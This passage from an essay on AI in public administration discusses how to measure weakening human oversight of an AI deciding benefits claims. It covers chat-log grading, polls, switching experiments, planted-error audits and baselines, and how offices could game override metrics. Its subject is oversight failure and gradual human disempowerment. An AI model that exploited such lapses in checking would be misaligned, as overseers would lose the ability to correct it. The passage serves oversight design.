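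Correcting the mistake may not lead people to act. When Tiede and colleagues told participants that 68% of people were willing to donate, more said they would, but this had no obvious effect on actual donations.

### Chat logs and polls

Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they used to grade authority projection, so other AI companies could apply them to their own chat logs. To compare one year with the next, a company would need to regrade a fixed set of old conversations whenever it changed the grading model. It would also need to compare conversations on the same topic, since those about relationships raise far more concerns than those about software. Even a real rise in authority projection would only show how people treat a chatbot they chose to use, which may be a poor guide to how they regard an office's AI.

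Polls are easier to repeat, but they need identical wording to be comparable. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, compares two American polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and people were almost evenly split. Pew asked whether people were concerned or excited, and about five times as many were concerned.

Polls could also ask a question such as "If the office's AI refused your claim and you thought it was wrong, would you have a duty to accept its decision?" Asking this every year in the same words would track perceived legitimacy much more directly than asking whether AI is competent or developing too fast.

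### Telling approval from resignation

To find out whether claimants approve of the AI or have given up, the office could offer a human alternative with the same rules and waiting time and no extra fee or effort, and see who chooses it.

Many people stick with whatever they are given, so the office should vary the default. It could assign 1,000 claimants at random to the AI and 1,000 to an official, and let anyone switch by ticking a box. If 60% of the AI group switch and only 5% of the official's group do, most claimants had been putting up with the AI. If the figures are reversed, most prefer the AI. If hardly anyone switches in either group, most people don't mind which one decides or have never thought about it.

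The choice would show what people prefer but not whom they think they should obey. Some claimants might also choose an official because they hope to persuade them. The office can run the test only while it still employs officials who can decide claims.

Another method compares what people say publicly with what they say privately. Suppose the office asks half its staff, chosen at random, to vote on the AI by show of hands, and the other half to vote anonymously. If 70% support it openly but only 40% anonymously, the difference suggests that some people are hiding their doubts.

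This method could miss resignation, because people who have given up may be willing to say so. The anonymous questionnaire should also include a question about whether objecting would change anything. People who disapprove and think objecting is useless are resigned. Those who think objecting would help but stay quiet in front of colleagues may be worried about the consequences.

### Missing baselines and easy targets

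Most of these signs need a baseline. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that no external reference point exists for many of the systems they worry about. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an online essay, objects that their argument depends on institutions serving people well enough today, and that the rest needs re-examining if they don't. The benefits office has a small version of this problem. Finding that its officials catch half of the AI's errors would not by itself show that oversight had weakened, because they may never have caught more than half of one another's.

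Research provides little evidence of what normal human oversight looks like. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on human oversight of AI is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective.

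*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a mathematical measure that compares each person with her own starting point. Her loss is the gap between what she could have attained at the outset and what she actually attains under the AI's influence. This avoids having to define a normal amount of power, but anyone using the measure outside a mathematical model would still have to work out what she could have attained.

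Institutions can also learn to improve a figure without improving what it is meant to measure. An office with a target for overrides could have officials change trivial details. It could plant only obvious errors when testing whether officials catch them, or reduce appeals by making the form longer. The EDPS checklist suggests override frequency as a performance indicator but also treats a system that needs frequent intervention as badly designed, so a manager might have reasons to push the rate up or down.

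Outsiders could plant the errors and choose the files for audit, which would make cheating harder. The EDPS also describes a proposal by the researcher Laux to limit the terms of people in supervisory roles so they don't grow too close to the institution. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the AI should not hurt an official's career, even where managers measure how many cases each person completes.

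### Signs that could come early

Some signs would appear only after harm had been done. Successful appeals come after a decision has already hurt someone, and the government continued Robodebt through years of them before stopping it. If people perform worse without AI than they used to, they have already lost skills. Boudreaux adds that removing AI becomes costly and complex once it is part of many decision-making structures. Researchers at MIT describe a model in which very accurate AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, which erodes the knowledge they share. This erosion can have a tipping point, so a slow measured decline would not reliably show how much time remained before it.

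The link to an authorising decision can break much earlier, on the day a software update makes the AI's answer the default. After every update, an auditor could check what happens when an official does nothing. This would reveal the move from stage 2 to stage 3 before anyone had lost a skill.

Changes in how closely officials check the AI's work could show up within months. Office computers can record how long each file stays open, and a fall from six minutes to forty seconds would be a reason to plant some errors in the AI's work and see whether officials notice. The fall might be harmless if the AI had started writing good summaries, but officials should then still catch most of the planted errors. Anonymous staff surveys could also reveal doubts before anyone complains openly.

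Even the signs that appear late need a baseline measured before the AI is in use. In the month before it arrives, the office can test its officials on sample files and see how many of one another's mistakes they catch. Once they have worked with the AI for a few years, it will be too late to measure how well they did the job before.
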